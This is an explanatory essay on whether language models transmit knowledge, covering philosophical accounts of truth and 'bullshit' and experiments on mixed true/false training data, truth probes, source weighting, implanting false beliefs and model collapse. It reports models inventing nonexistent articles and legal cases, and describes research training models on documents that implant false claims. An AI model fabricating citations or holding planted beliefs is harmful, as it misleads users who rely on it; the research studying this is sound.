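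He could reply that a newspaper reader can see which page they are on, while a chatbot writes about Shakespeare and about an article that doesn't exist in the same assured prose. The user's method is then just "believe what the chatbot says", which easily leads to false beliefs. This reply seems right for a user who can't tell common facts from rare ones. It is weaker if the user can, or if the model reliably says "I don't know" when it lacks a fact.

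### When the likeliest words are true

When enough people have looked something up and written it down, the most likely continuation of a sentence about it is usually true. Owain Evans, who co-wrote *Truthful AI*, develops this idea in an essay he calls "quick takes", written when GPT-4 and Claude 3 were current. He suspects that a model that answers without writing out any reasoning draws on many human answers in its training text rather than weighing the evidence, and that it gives more weight to answers that are relevant and resemble sources that led to truthful answers in post-training. He compares this to averaging many people's forecasts, which is often more accurate than most of the individual forecasts.

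On this account, a model may be more reliable than any one of its sources, because a typing error in one biography of Shakespeare matters little when hundreds of others don't repeat it. Pooling doesn't help with errors that most writers share, and Shakespeare's exact birthday may be one of them. Many pages give 23 April, but that date is a tradition, and the register records only his baptism on 26 April. If he had been born on 22 April, the register might well look the same, and most writers would probably still give 23 April. So when a model answers "23 April 1564", the year may depend on the facts but the day only on what other writers have said.

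A more ambitious reply is that a program can't predict text of this kind well unless it represents the facts behind the text. The people who wrote the corpus were describing one world, so their sentences fit together in ways that a list of common phrases would miss. Owain Evans mentions the question of whether President Eisenhower was born before George Orwell. GPT-4 struggled with such questions when the birth years were close, but a model that gets this one right without visible reasoning has probably combined two stored dates, since few people will have written the answer down. If so, Scientific American was too quick to say there is little reason to think outputs are connected to internal representations.

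Even then, a model could represent what people generally write about the world rather than how the world is. The two agree on Eisenhower's birth year but may differ on Shakespeare's birthday. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, describe truth in language models as relative to the training data, and develop a theory on which it is a kind of consensus. That may be a good description of what a model has learned, but a reader who asks when Shakespeare was born wants the actual date, which doesn't depend on consensus. Experiments that train models on mixtures of true and false statements can test whether a model has come to represent what people generally write or what is true.

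### Words that inherit their meaning

Some scholars compare a language model to a library or a printing press, which passes on what people wrote without having thoughts of its own. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald call this view *bibliotechnism*. They spend the first half of the paper defending it against the objection that models write new sentences that still seem meaningful.

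They first imagine a page falling out of a biography of Shakespeare and into a faulty photocopier. The copies still refer to Shakespeare, because the right sort of causal chain connects them to what the biographer wrote. They call this *derivative* meaning. They then imagine a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". They call the result "false, but meaningful", because the individual words inherit their meaning and the sentence inherits its grammatical structure.

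Copying and recombining text can therefore preserve its meaning without preserving its truth. Every sentence in an invented biography can be meaningful. Their paper also offers a rough test that can be applied to facts. A program passes on a feature of its data if its outputs would have the feature if the data had it, and lack the feature if the data lacked it. Suppose the feature is giving 1564 as the year of Shakespeare's birth. If every biography had said 1565, a model trained on them would almost certainly say 1565. The name-swapping program would keep the year in each sentence but could attach it to anyone, so it would pass a test of grammar and fail one of birth dates. Passing the factual test shows only that the model's answer depends on the corpus. Whether the corpus reflects the facts of Shakespeare's life depends on the register and the biographers.

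In the second half of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald argue against the library view. Models appear to invent new names and use them to refer to new things, and a new name can't get its reference from a corpus that never used it for that thing. They argue that the easier explanation is that models have some beliefs, desires and intentions. *Interpretationists* would count this as evidence that models do have them, because they hold that a system has such states if and only if that hypothesis explains its behaviour well.

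If they are right, this undercuts Pritchard's claim that a model is not the kind of thing that can present what it believes. But it doesn't make the model more accurate, because a person who believes a rumour is no more reliable than a program that repeats it.

### Judging the sentence instead of the speaker

Wyatt suggests judging the program's output rather than its state. On his account, an assertion that someone offers as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. In one of his examples, ChatGPT is asked for five recent articles on a theory of truth and supplies five that don't exist. In another, Claude is asked to review a draft paper as a strict referee would and finds serious flaws that its author had missed. Hicks and colleagues have to call both responses bullshit, while Wyatt can apply the word only to the list of articles.

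Being true is not enough to pass. He takes an example from Florian Cova, in which a waiter in Nice describes a dish as the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence, and the customer receives sardines in oil. The name does correspond to the dish, since an experienced diner could have worked out what was coming, but it doesn't help this customer decide what to order.

The account classifies finished answers sensibly, but a reader has to decide whether to rely on an answer before knowing if it is any good. If a model guesses a stranger's birthday and is right by luck, the answer furthers the inquiry and so seems to pass. Wyatt's slides address this with a further definition that again considers the process. Something is bullshit*ting* when it carries out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. By this definition, a model that guesses birthdays is bullshitting even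 when it guesses correctly, but the same model is not bullshitting when it names capital cities.

That is close to judging separately how sensitive each kind of answer is to the facts, but it is more lenient. A process that gave useless answers 40% of the time would not count as bullshitting, though few people would want to rely on it for a drug dose.

### A documented year, an invented article and a museum

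The arguments differ most clearly when applied to particular answers, the first being Shakespeare's birth year. The model's answer is sensitive to the fact in the same way as an answer about Einstein's birthday, through a long chain of writers that here goes back to a record made at the time. The answer also looks safe, since no small change to the corpus would alter it. Hicks and colleagues would still call it bullshit, which may be a fair comment on the program but gives a reader no reason to doubt the year. Pritchard's conclusion is hardest to defend here, unless "generative AI" must be treated as a single source across all subjects.

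Invented citations are the sceptics' strongest case. According to Scientific American, a lawyer used ChatGPT in 2023 to research a legal brief, and the brief cited cases that did not exist. A model can learn the standard form of a citation (names, a year, a title) from millions of examples, but which names, year and title belong together is an arbitrary fact. Agreement among sources doesn't help, because there are no sources for an article nobody wrote. On the library view, an invented citation looks convincing because the surnames and journal title may refer to real people and a real journal, even though the citation as a whole refers to nothing.

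If a language model lists five articles and three turn out to be real, a reader who simply trusted the list doesn't know that those three exist, because the same process could easily have made them up too. Looking each article up in a catalogue solves the problem. Asking a second model trained on similar text is a much weaker check, since it may fail for the same reasons.

In the remaining case, a fact appears in the corpus only in synthetic text. Suppose a model wrote forty web pages about a small-town museum, all giving 1974 as the year it opened, and the corpus contains no human account of the date. A later model trained on those pages answers "1974". The earlier model may have copied the year from the museum's founding deed, in which case the chain of sources back to the opening is short and quite possibly sound. Or it may have picked a likely year for such a museum. Both the forty pages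 and the later model could be identical in either case.

If the year was a guess, the later answer is insensitive and unsafe even if 1974 happens to be right. The forty pages count as a single source, so pooling them gives no protection, and weighting sources by how trustworthy they look could make matters worse if the pages read like an encyclopedia. If each output is judged by whether it helps, the lucky guess passes. Hicks and colleagues would give the same verdict whether the year came from the deed or from a guess, although only the deed depends on the museum. Dretske's principle separates the two cases because it applies to every link, including those that the final text doesn't reveal. Lederman and Mahowald set aside machine-written text in the corpus. Their account of meaning probably extends to it, since a copy of a copy still refers to Shakespeare, but accuracy isn't preserved in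 a similar way.

### Which premises are empirical

Much of the disagreement turns on claims about how models behave, which researchers can test.

| Premise | Where it matters | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the process responds to whether text is true | Hicks and colleagues | Measure accuracy before and after post-training that rewards correct answers |
| Outputs have no connection to a representation of the facts | Hicks and colleagues | Study a model's internal states where the true statement is not the popular one |
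| A usually accurate model could easily have been wrong | Pritchard | Reword questions and sample repeatedly, with common and rare facts kept apart |
| Errors in human answers mostly cancel out | Owain Evans | Trace how many sources for an answer are independent |
| Answers change when the relevant text changes | The library view | Train again on a corpus with the fact altered |

Experiments cannot show whether other premises are true, such as that knowledge requires safety or that "bullshit" describes a process rather than a product. Fierro and colleagues review five standard definitions of knowledge and state none of them in terms of safety or sensitivity. In their survey, philosophers and computer scientists preferred different definitions. Someone who defines knowledge as true belief that fits with a person's other beliefs could accept every measurement Pritchard might ask for and still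 say that people learn Shakespeare's birth year from a chatbot.

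## Experiments: training on a mixture of true and false statements

Web pages often contradict one another, and training corpora do not label which pages are wrong. It is hard to learn how training handles these contradictions by studying a commercial model, because nobody has checked every sentence in its corpus. Researchers therefore write small corpora, so that they know which statements are false, how often each appears and whether the errors follow a pattern.

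### One problem, two answers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one. One problem was to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution multiplies out the bracket to get 6x + 15, then subtracts 4x to get 2x + 15.

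In one version of the corpus, each incorrect solution contains a *random error*, such as a slip in the last step that gives 2x + 11. In another version, the incorrect solutions contain a *coherent error*, the same false rule applied to every problem of a given type. For brackets, the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, so 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the final answer is 2x + 5.

A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in this corpus would give the correct solution half of the probability. To see whether trained models do better, Krestnikov listed every incorrect solution that the error-making program could have written for a problem (12 on average, in the version with random errors) and computed

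share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(false<sub>1</sub>) + … + P(false<sub>n</sub>)]

A share above 50% means the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than its frequency in the corpus. The pairwise score in the table is an older measure of the same tendency.

| Model size (parameters) | Correct share, random errors | Pairwise score, random errors | Correct share, coherent error |
|---|---|---|---|
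| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When the false solutions contained random errors, the 86-million-parameter model assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution. When they followed the coherent rule, it assigned 48.8%, about what frequency alone would produce. The shortfall from 50% is mostly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the figure was 49.3%.

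Small models assign some probability to solutions that never appeared in training, so the low shares for the smallest models don't mean that they favoured errors. Even on a related corpus with no false solutions, a model with 3.5 million parameters assigned the correct solution a probability of only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest of the four models. On a second corpus, with a different generator, the advantage over random errors was already visible at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

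Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, gave similar results. On problems that were not in the training data, the correct share ranged from 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and from 49.3% to 50.7% against the coherent rule. These models are still far smaller than commercial ones, and they were trained only on mathematics.

A rougher test on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs is consistent with the result for coherent errors. Krestnikov replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan", and trained models on an even mix of true and altered paragraphs. The models gave the true paragraph the higher probability in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs.

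The one exception was a false rule that added a fixed amount to the first product in a calculation and left the remaining steps correct. With this rule, the correct share rose to 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, so it isn't clear which properties allow a false rule to do as well as the correct one.

### Why the usual score is too high

Most research on contradictory training data uses a pairwise score, which measures how often a model gives a correct solution a higher probability than a single incorrect one. The model with 86 million parameters scored 87.4% when the incorrect solutions contained random errors.

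Suppose, however, that a model has no such preference. It gives half of its probability to the correct solution and spreads the other half evenly over 12 possible errors, so each error gets about 4%. The pairwise score is then 100%, because a model that doesn't know which error to expect makes the correct solution more probable than any single error.

Krestnikov estimates that this inflates the effect three- to fourfold. The correct solution is 9.0 percentage points above chance when the comparison covers every possible error, 27.6 points above when it covers only the error that appears in the corpus, and 37.4 points above by the pairwise score. With a coherent error there is only one false solution, so the problem doesn't arise. (The same is true of the Wikipedia test, where each paragraph had one altered version.)

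### Claims the author withdrew

The paper's title refers to an explanation that Krestnikov now treats only as a motivation. Learning to predict text is closely related to compressing it. A correct rule takes up little space and solves thousands of problems, while each random error has to be stored separately. Training might therefore favour the truth, and this effect should grow as the false alternative becomes more complicated.

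The first version of the paper supported this idea with models trained on several competing false rules, one chosen at random for each problem. The correct solution won 47% of pairwise comparisons with one false rule and 79% with two. But its share of the probability hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, and with ten rules it was 38.7%. The pairwise score rose because the same amount of probability was divided among more wrong answers.

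Krestnikov then tried a single false rule that required the model to store a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. At 86 million parameters, the model was correct 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% of the time, respectively, so making the false rule more complicated did not increase accuracy. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that models do worse than chance against coherent errors and that the preference for correct answers appears at every model size.

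### Errors a model can predict

The result did depend on whether the model could predict which error would appear. In a further experiment, each problem kept the same 17 or 18 possible wrong answers, but the method of choosing one for the corpus varied. In the version that was easiest to learn, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error. If that number ended in 7, for example, the wrong answer was always off by the same amount.

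| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Correct share, 474 million parameters |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| From the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| From the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| From the last digit of one number | 43.4% |

The models in the bottom row still favoured the correct answer, which held 65.1% of the probability against the particular error that the pattern selects. They may have shifted toward the false pattern or become less certain of the correct answer. Krestnikov cannot tell which, because he deleted the trained models and saved only the ratios.

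Models also favoured the false solution more often when more of the solutions followed the coherent false rule. They favoured it in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Random errors did less damage, even in large numbers. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the correct share was 36.1%, well above the 20% expected from frequency alone.

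### When a model outplays its teachers

The correct answer's share of the probability is how often a model would be right if it picked answers in proportion to their probabilities. Many systems instead favour the most likely answer, which can make them right much more often. If the correct answer has 40% and four different errors have 15% each, a model that always picks the most likely answer is always right, but if a single error has the whole 60%, the model is always wrong.

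This probably partly explains another of Krestnikov's results. When models with 86 million parameters wrote out their most likely solution to each of 500 test problems, the one trained alongside random errors solved 52.8% of them, compared with 35.5% for the one trained alongside the coherent rule.

In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues used the same effect to produce a chess program stronger than the players it learned from. They trained it on transcripts of online games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at a rating of around 1,500 when it nearly always chose its most likely move. They proved that choosing moves this way can act like a majority vote among the players. Pooling independent reports can similarly give a better answer than any single report.

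The vote works because weak players make different mistakes. In a given position, one player leaves a knight undefended, another overlooks a check, and most find the sensible move. If they all made the same mistake, the model would learn it too. A model trained on the games of players rated up to 1,500 did not outplay them, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to less variety in those players' moves.

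Chess is a favourable case because every player can see the board, so each move is a separate, imperfect response to the same position. Websites that copy a date from one another don't each work out the date separately.

Popular misconceptions are errors that many writers share. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of these misconceptions. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models generally did worst. These scores predate the post-training that removed many such errors. Krestnikov describes the experiments with coherent errors as a controlled version of the TruthfulQA result, because in both cases nothing in training leads the model to discard a falsehood that many texts state consistently.

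### A marker of truth inside the model

The text around a statement may also help a model judge whether the statement is true. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects early on that the page is unreliable can better predict the rest of it. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose this as one way a model could develop an internal marker of truth.

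They looked for this kind of clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the labelled events were false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false events were scattered at random. This evidence is indirect because such labels normally record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as "false".

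The main experiment uses an artificial language. Every training example has four parts, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In most examples both answers are correct, and in the rest both are random. A model that detects a wrong first answer can therefore predict that the second will be random too. If half of the examples are false, this lowers its prediction loss by one bit per example. If only 1% are false, the reduction is about 0.08 bits, but the marker still appeared in the experiments.

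In their simplest model, the marker arises in several steps.

1. The model memorises the usual answer for each subject, such as Paris for the capital of France.
2. When it reads the subject and an answer together, it combines the stored answer with the one in the text.
3. If the two match, they largely cancel out and leave a small internal signal. If they differ, a larger signal remains.
4. A standard component called normalisation rescales the signal. After a match, this makes the next prediction more confident, and after a mismatch it makes the prediction more spread out.

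A slightly more realistic version, trained with 1% false examples, memorised the answers within about 1,000 training steps. The marker appeared abruptly after around 7,500 steps, when the model had processed about a million examples. It did not appear in this version when every training example was true, since there were no false examples to distinguish from true ones.

Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar sequence in small models trained on ordinary English sentences. They also tested Llama 3 8B, which had not been trained on their data. After two true sentences about what language people speak, the correct answer to another such question was about 4.6 times as probable as after two false ones. Shifting the model's internal state in the "true" direction generally raised the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. This suggests that Llama uses its marker to make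 predictions, but it doesn't show that the marker arose the way the toy model's did.

"True" here means only the most frequent answer, so the marker can help a model avoid errors that are rare in its corpus, but not errors that are more common than the correct answer.

### The marker depends on wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested how well such markers work when the wording changes. They used *probes*, small classifiers meant to separate true statements from false ones, in most cases based on a model's internal activity. They trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models from four families. Then they altered the statements by adding typing errors, reordering the words in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish.

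On simple, unaltered statements, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly in Llama 3.1 8B, scoring at least 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Typing errors and odd word order lowered scores roughly in line with how unlikely the altered text was under the model. Translation lowered them more than this likelihood would predict. The researchers trained new probes on the altered statements, so the failure seems to come from how the model represents those statements rather than from probes that had learned the wrong cue.

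The problem also affected facts that a model could get right in a standard test, and better coverage of a topic in the training data did not seem to prevent it. Some of the changes, such as rewording text to sound like Yoda, are unnatural, as Haller and colleagues accept, but misspelled names and translated questions are common.

These findings are compatible with the mechanism in the toy model, which must retrieve a stored answer before comparing it with the text. If a misspelling interferes with retrieval, the comparison should fail too. A probe that works well on textbook sentences may therefore be a poor lie detector for other text, even if the model has stored the relevant fact.

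### Whether models learn which sources to trust

A model could in principle learn to give more weight to more reliable sources. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this with meaningless tags in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023). They gave famous people random aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra, and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions of the aliases and on questions with answers. One tag marked definitions that agreed with the answers, and the other marked definitions that did not. For example, an alias defined as Socrates might come with answers that were wrong for Socrates.

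The researchers then trained the model further on new definitions with both tags, but without questions and answers. When asked about the new aliases, the model used the definitions more often if they carried the previously reliable tag. It had learned to reproduce both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference lay in how it used them. The effect was small and first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters.

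When the researchers asked the model directly who an alias referred to, it did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one, which did not fit the other results. They could not explain this. When they combined the two stages of training, the model did better with the reliable tag.

A tag was "reliable" in this experiment if its definitions helped predict other text in the corpus. This criterion will often favour accurate sources, because accurate accounts tend to agree. But a source that repeats a common misconception would also look reliable if enough other pages repeated it.

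Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied source labels in a different setting. They trained models on invented biographies. One-eighth of the text was useful, describing people who each appeared 100 times, and the rest was "junk" about a huge number of people who hardly ever appeared. The junk reduced the amount that the models stored about the people in the useful text by a factor of up to 20. When every useful biography began with the same special token, the reduction was only about twofold, and with 300 appearances per person instead of 100, it disappeared.

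The junk consisted of facts that appeared too rarely for the models to learn, rather than false statements. The experiment therefore shows that a label can help a model learn from repeated, useful text, but it doesn't show that a label can help the model identify true statements. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that developers could use web domains such as wikipedia.org as labels.

Later studies added information about each document, such as its web address, during ordinary pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that placing web addresses before documents made training more efficient. Tests with scrambled addresses suggest that the main benefit comes from grouping documents by source. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them, while quality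 scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) partly revised that finding by showing that detailed quality scores worked about as well as addresses, though combining the two brought no further gain.

Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial grammars and found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt. All of these studies measured general performance or text prediction, and none directly tested whether source labels make a model more likely to choose the true statement when its sources disagree.

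*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested more directly how models handle conflicting sources. It gave 13 open models contradictory information from invented sources to read while answering. The models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media, but repeating the claim from the less credible source reversed this preference.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes a test in which two models read a source's prediction, and how often that source was right, before answering multiple-choice questions with four options. The models moved toward the predicted answer even when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is no better than guessing, and even when it was 0%, which should have ruled that answer out.

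### Training a model on false documents

The mixtures described so far included both true and false statements in the same training run. Other experiments take a finished model and train it further on documents that consistently support a false claim, which conflicts with what the model learned in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues, whose model learned a false oven temperature, tested 24 false claims and compared this kind of training with stating the claim persuasively in the model's instructions and with editing the model's parameters directly.

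Instructions worked well until someone questioned the false claim, and then the model often abandoned it. Direct editing often changed one answer without changing related ones. Training on documents had the most lasting effect. Telling the model that it had recently been trained on something false, and should reason from first principles, only slightly reduced its use of the claim. A second model that argued against the claim over four turns usually failed to make the first model abandon it, except for some of the least plausible claims.

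Longer reasoning did not help much either. The researchers varied the reasoning length of Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, up to about 1,200 tokens, and this had almost no effect on how often it gave the false answer. In one example, the model's reasoning included the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses the same approach with five false claims, including that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban they had rejected. For each claim, it uses 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total. This kind of training leaves detectable traces inside the model, so someone who can compare the model's internal activity before and after training may be able to find out what the documents were about, but the model's users can't make that comparison.

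Training a model on a new answer doesn't always displace the old one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and then trained them on a different answer. When asked for the cure, the models gave the new answer, but when asked to check a proposed cure, they often accepted either the old answer or the new one. The new sentences had not contradicted the old answer. Slocum and colleagues used much more detailed documents and found that their model's internal marker of truth usually switched, classifying the false claim as true and the original fact as false.

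The researchers then looked for any internal difference that would separate implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20 true and 20 false claims, and fitted probes to detect the false ones. The probes caught most of them, but missed three of the five plausible claims about events before the end of the model's pretraining text. They also missed every claim about later events, such as the claim that in January 2025 Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries. The pretraining text couldn't have contradicted that claim, because it ended before the supposed withdrawal.

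## Experiments: training models on the answers of earlier models

Slocum and colleagues set out to teach their model falsehoods, but training on an earlier model's text can also introduce unintended errors, because the earlier model makes mistakes and leaves out whatever it never learned. Small losses can add up along a *lineage*, a series of models that each learn at least partly from the one before. Facts that few sources mention are usually lost first.

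### How the loop loses rare facts

In its strictest form, the loop has four steps.

1. Developers train a first model on text that people wrote.
2. That model writes a new corpus.
3. Developers set the human text aside and train a second model on the new corpus alone.
4. The second model writes the next corpus, and so on.

The simplest model that can run this loop is a table. It counts how often each statement appears in its corpus, then produces statements at random at the same rates. Suppose each corpus has 1,000 statements. A fact that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the table's output is missing from the next corpus with probability

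0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.37

A fact with a frequency of 1 in 100 is missing from a sample of 1,000 with probability 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. Once a fact is missing, its frequency in the next table is zero, so it can never be produced again.

A fact that survives the first round can still disappear in the second. The rarer fact has about a 63% chance of disappearing by the third round and about an 84% chance by the tenth. For the more common fact, the chance by the tenth round is about 18%.

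Unlike a table, a language model gives some probability to almost any sentence, so a lost birthday could reappear, but only by chance. If the next model starts as a copy of an existing one, it may also still store facts that the new corpus omits. A fact is lost for good when both the corpus and the model lack it and no outside data comes in.

Chance also affects questions on which the text disagrees. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) studied a broad class of simple statistical models that includes the table. They proved that without outside data, each statement's share stays the same from round to round when averaged over many runs, but drifts at random in any single run. In the table, the drift continues until only one statement is left, and each statement's chance of being the one left equals its original share.

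Suppose that for each of many bridges, 70 of 100 statements give the true opening year and 30 give the same wrong one. A model that picks the most common answer is right about every bridge at first. After enough rounds of training on earlier models' answers, the statements about each bridge all agree, but they give the true year for only 70% of the bridges. For the other 30%, every statement gives the wrong year, so a model can't detect the error by comparing them.

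This takeover is slow. With 100 statements per bridge, it takes about 120 rounds on average, and the time grows in proportion to the number of statements. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) likewise conclude in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that simple models trained on many samples take a long time to forget. But rare facts can vanish within a few rounds because the training text contains so few copies of them.

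Random sampling is only one source of loss. *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists two more from earlier research: a model may be too small to represent its training text accurately, and training tends to favour patterns that are easy to learn. *FORTIFAI* (Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) adds that the usual ways of generating text favour likely words, so even a perfect model of human writing would overproduce what is already common.

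In the bridge example, favouring likely answers would help at first. A model that always gave the most common year would replace the 70-to-30 split with only true statements in a single round. But if most statements about a bridge started out wrong, it would make them all wrong, and it would write even less about obscure bridges.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested the order in which two models with 7 billion parameters lost forms of language over ten generations. They measured grammar and style rather than facts, and found that rarer forms disappeared before common ones. One of their measures, of how systematically sentence structure matched meaning, rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so an experiment that stopped after three generations would have shown only the improvement.

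### Replacing the old text or adding to it

Research on model collapse goes back mainly to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024), by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. They fine-tuned language models for ten generations, with five random starts, keeping none of the original data in one version and 10% in the other. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026), which took approximate values from the published charts, found signs of collapse in both versions. *Synthetic Data Distorts Models*, an article about the team's earlier paper, reports that 10% real data significantly reduced the decline. Keeping a small share of the original text therefore seems to have slowed the damage without preventing it.

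Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year with *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, in which each new batch of data is added to the earlier real and synthetic data instead of replacing it. *Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse* summarises the objection that earlier experiments caused collapse by deleting past data and training largely or entirely on the latest model's output.

The table shows why accumulation helps. Suppose the original 1,000 statements stay in the corpus and each round adds 1,000 more generated from the current table. After ten rounds the corpus holds 11,000 statements. A fact that appeared once in the original text is still there, although its share may have fallen as low as 1 in 11,000.

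Accumulation also limits the random drift. Take the variance that one round of replacement adds to a statement's share as one unit. Ten rounds of replacement then add up to about ten units, at least while the share is still near its starting value. With accumulation, each new batch is a smaller part of the whole corpus, so the successive rounds add at most about

1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

units, a sum that never exceeds 0.65 however long the loop runs. Endless accumulation therefore disturbs the frequencies less than a single round of replacement does.

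*Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of combining real and synthetic data on two standard problems in statistics and on fine-tuning a language model. The results again support the view that developers can contain collapse by managing how they use the available data.

Accumulating data does not always prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, if the number of samples grows slowly with the number of rounds. It also constructs artificial cases that violate those assumptions, where a method that works well on real data collapses arbitrarily quickly on accumulated synthetic data.

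*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* reports a less hopeful result for models that fit a bell curve. These models eventually collapse if developers mix real data into each generation but gradually reduce its share. The results probably differ because of what happens to old text. An accumulated corpus still contains every original statement even when the share of real data is tiny, whereas a new mixture for each generation may not.

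Even at its best, accumulation adds no information about the world beyond what the original text contained. It also preserves false statements, including any that the models generate.

### Eight definitions of collapse

Part of the dispute is over the definition of model collapse. Guo and colleagues note that Schaeffer and colleagues identified eight distinct definitions in 2025. Shabgahi and colleagues cite the same work for its criticism that many studies simulate collapse under unrealistic conditions, such as training on only synthetic data.

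The same model can count as collapsed under one definition and not under another. Jangjoo and colleagues say a model has collapsed when it can represent only a few possibilities. Shabgahi and colleagues use the term for a gradual drift away from the real distribution, which is a much weaker condition. Dohmatob and colleagues studied "strong" collapse, in which a larger training set stops improving the model. According to Keisha and colleagues, Dohmatob and colleagues found that as little as 1% synthetic data could cause strong collapse. A model could collapse in this sense and still answer most questions correctly.

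None of these definitions involves truth. A lineage of models could lose rare turns of phrase without losing any facts. It could also lose facts while still writing fluently, which Keisha and colleagues call *knowledge collapse*. A test of how well a model predicts text can miss this loss, because a wrong year changes only one word in an otherwise ordinary sentence.

### Three experiments that measured facts

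Few experiments that train models on earlier models' answers have tested facts directly. Keisha and colleagues and Shabgahi and colleagues did so. *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) also did, testing whether answers to medical research questions kept the right diseases and chemicals. The three experiments differ so much that their numbers can't be compared directly.

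| | Keisha and colleagues | Bhandari and Lingthep | Shabgahi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 0.5 and 3 billion | Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, 1 billion each |
| Training text | 8,000 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens | 5,000 biomedical questions with source passages | Wikipedia articles; also a mixture with reasoning and mathematics |
| Length | Up to 15 generations | First model and three synthetic rounds | Six stages |
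| Human text after the start | 75%, 50% or none | The questions and source passages, but not the answers | A new batch at every stage |
| Control | None without synthetic text | The same training repeated on human answers | A modified training method, but no lineage on human text only |
| Test of facts | 500 multiple-choice questions | Names shared with a reference answer or source | Choosing a true continuation over a false one |

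Keisha and colleagues describe three stages. The model first keeps its accuracy, then gives wrong answers in the correct format, and finally stops producing sensible answers. The second stage came late with 25% synthetic text, around the middle of the experiment with 50%, and early with 100%. In the 100% case, the model then broke down completely, and its passages repeated phrases such as "the neighboring kingdoms of the neighboring kingdoms".

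In one example, the model was given a passage about Hernando Cortés and had to choose why the Spanish came to the Americas. The correct answer was to expand the territories under Spanish control. With 25% synthetic text, the model chose this answer in generation 4, but by generation 6 it chose "escaping oppression at home" with a probability of 93.6%. A user who judged accuracy by the model's confidence would have had no sign of the error.

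The format of the prompt also affected when the model failed. On questions about American history, with 50% synthetic text, it failed at about generation 6 when the prompt included worked examples, generation 7 for plain multiple-choice questions, and generation 8 for short-answer questions. Some of the decline therefore came from the model losing its ability to handle a format, which can happen even if it still stores the fact.

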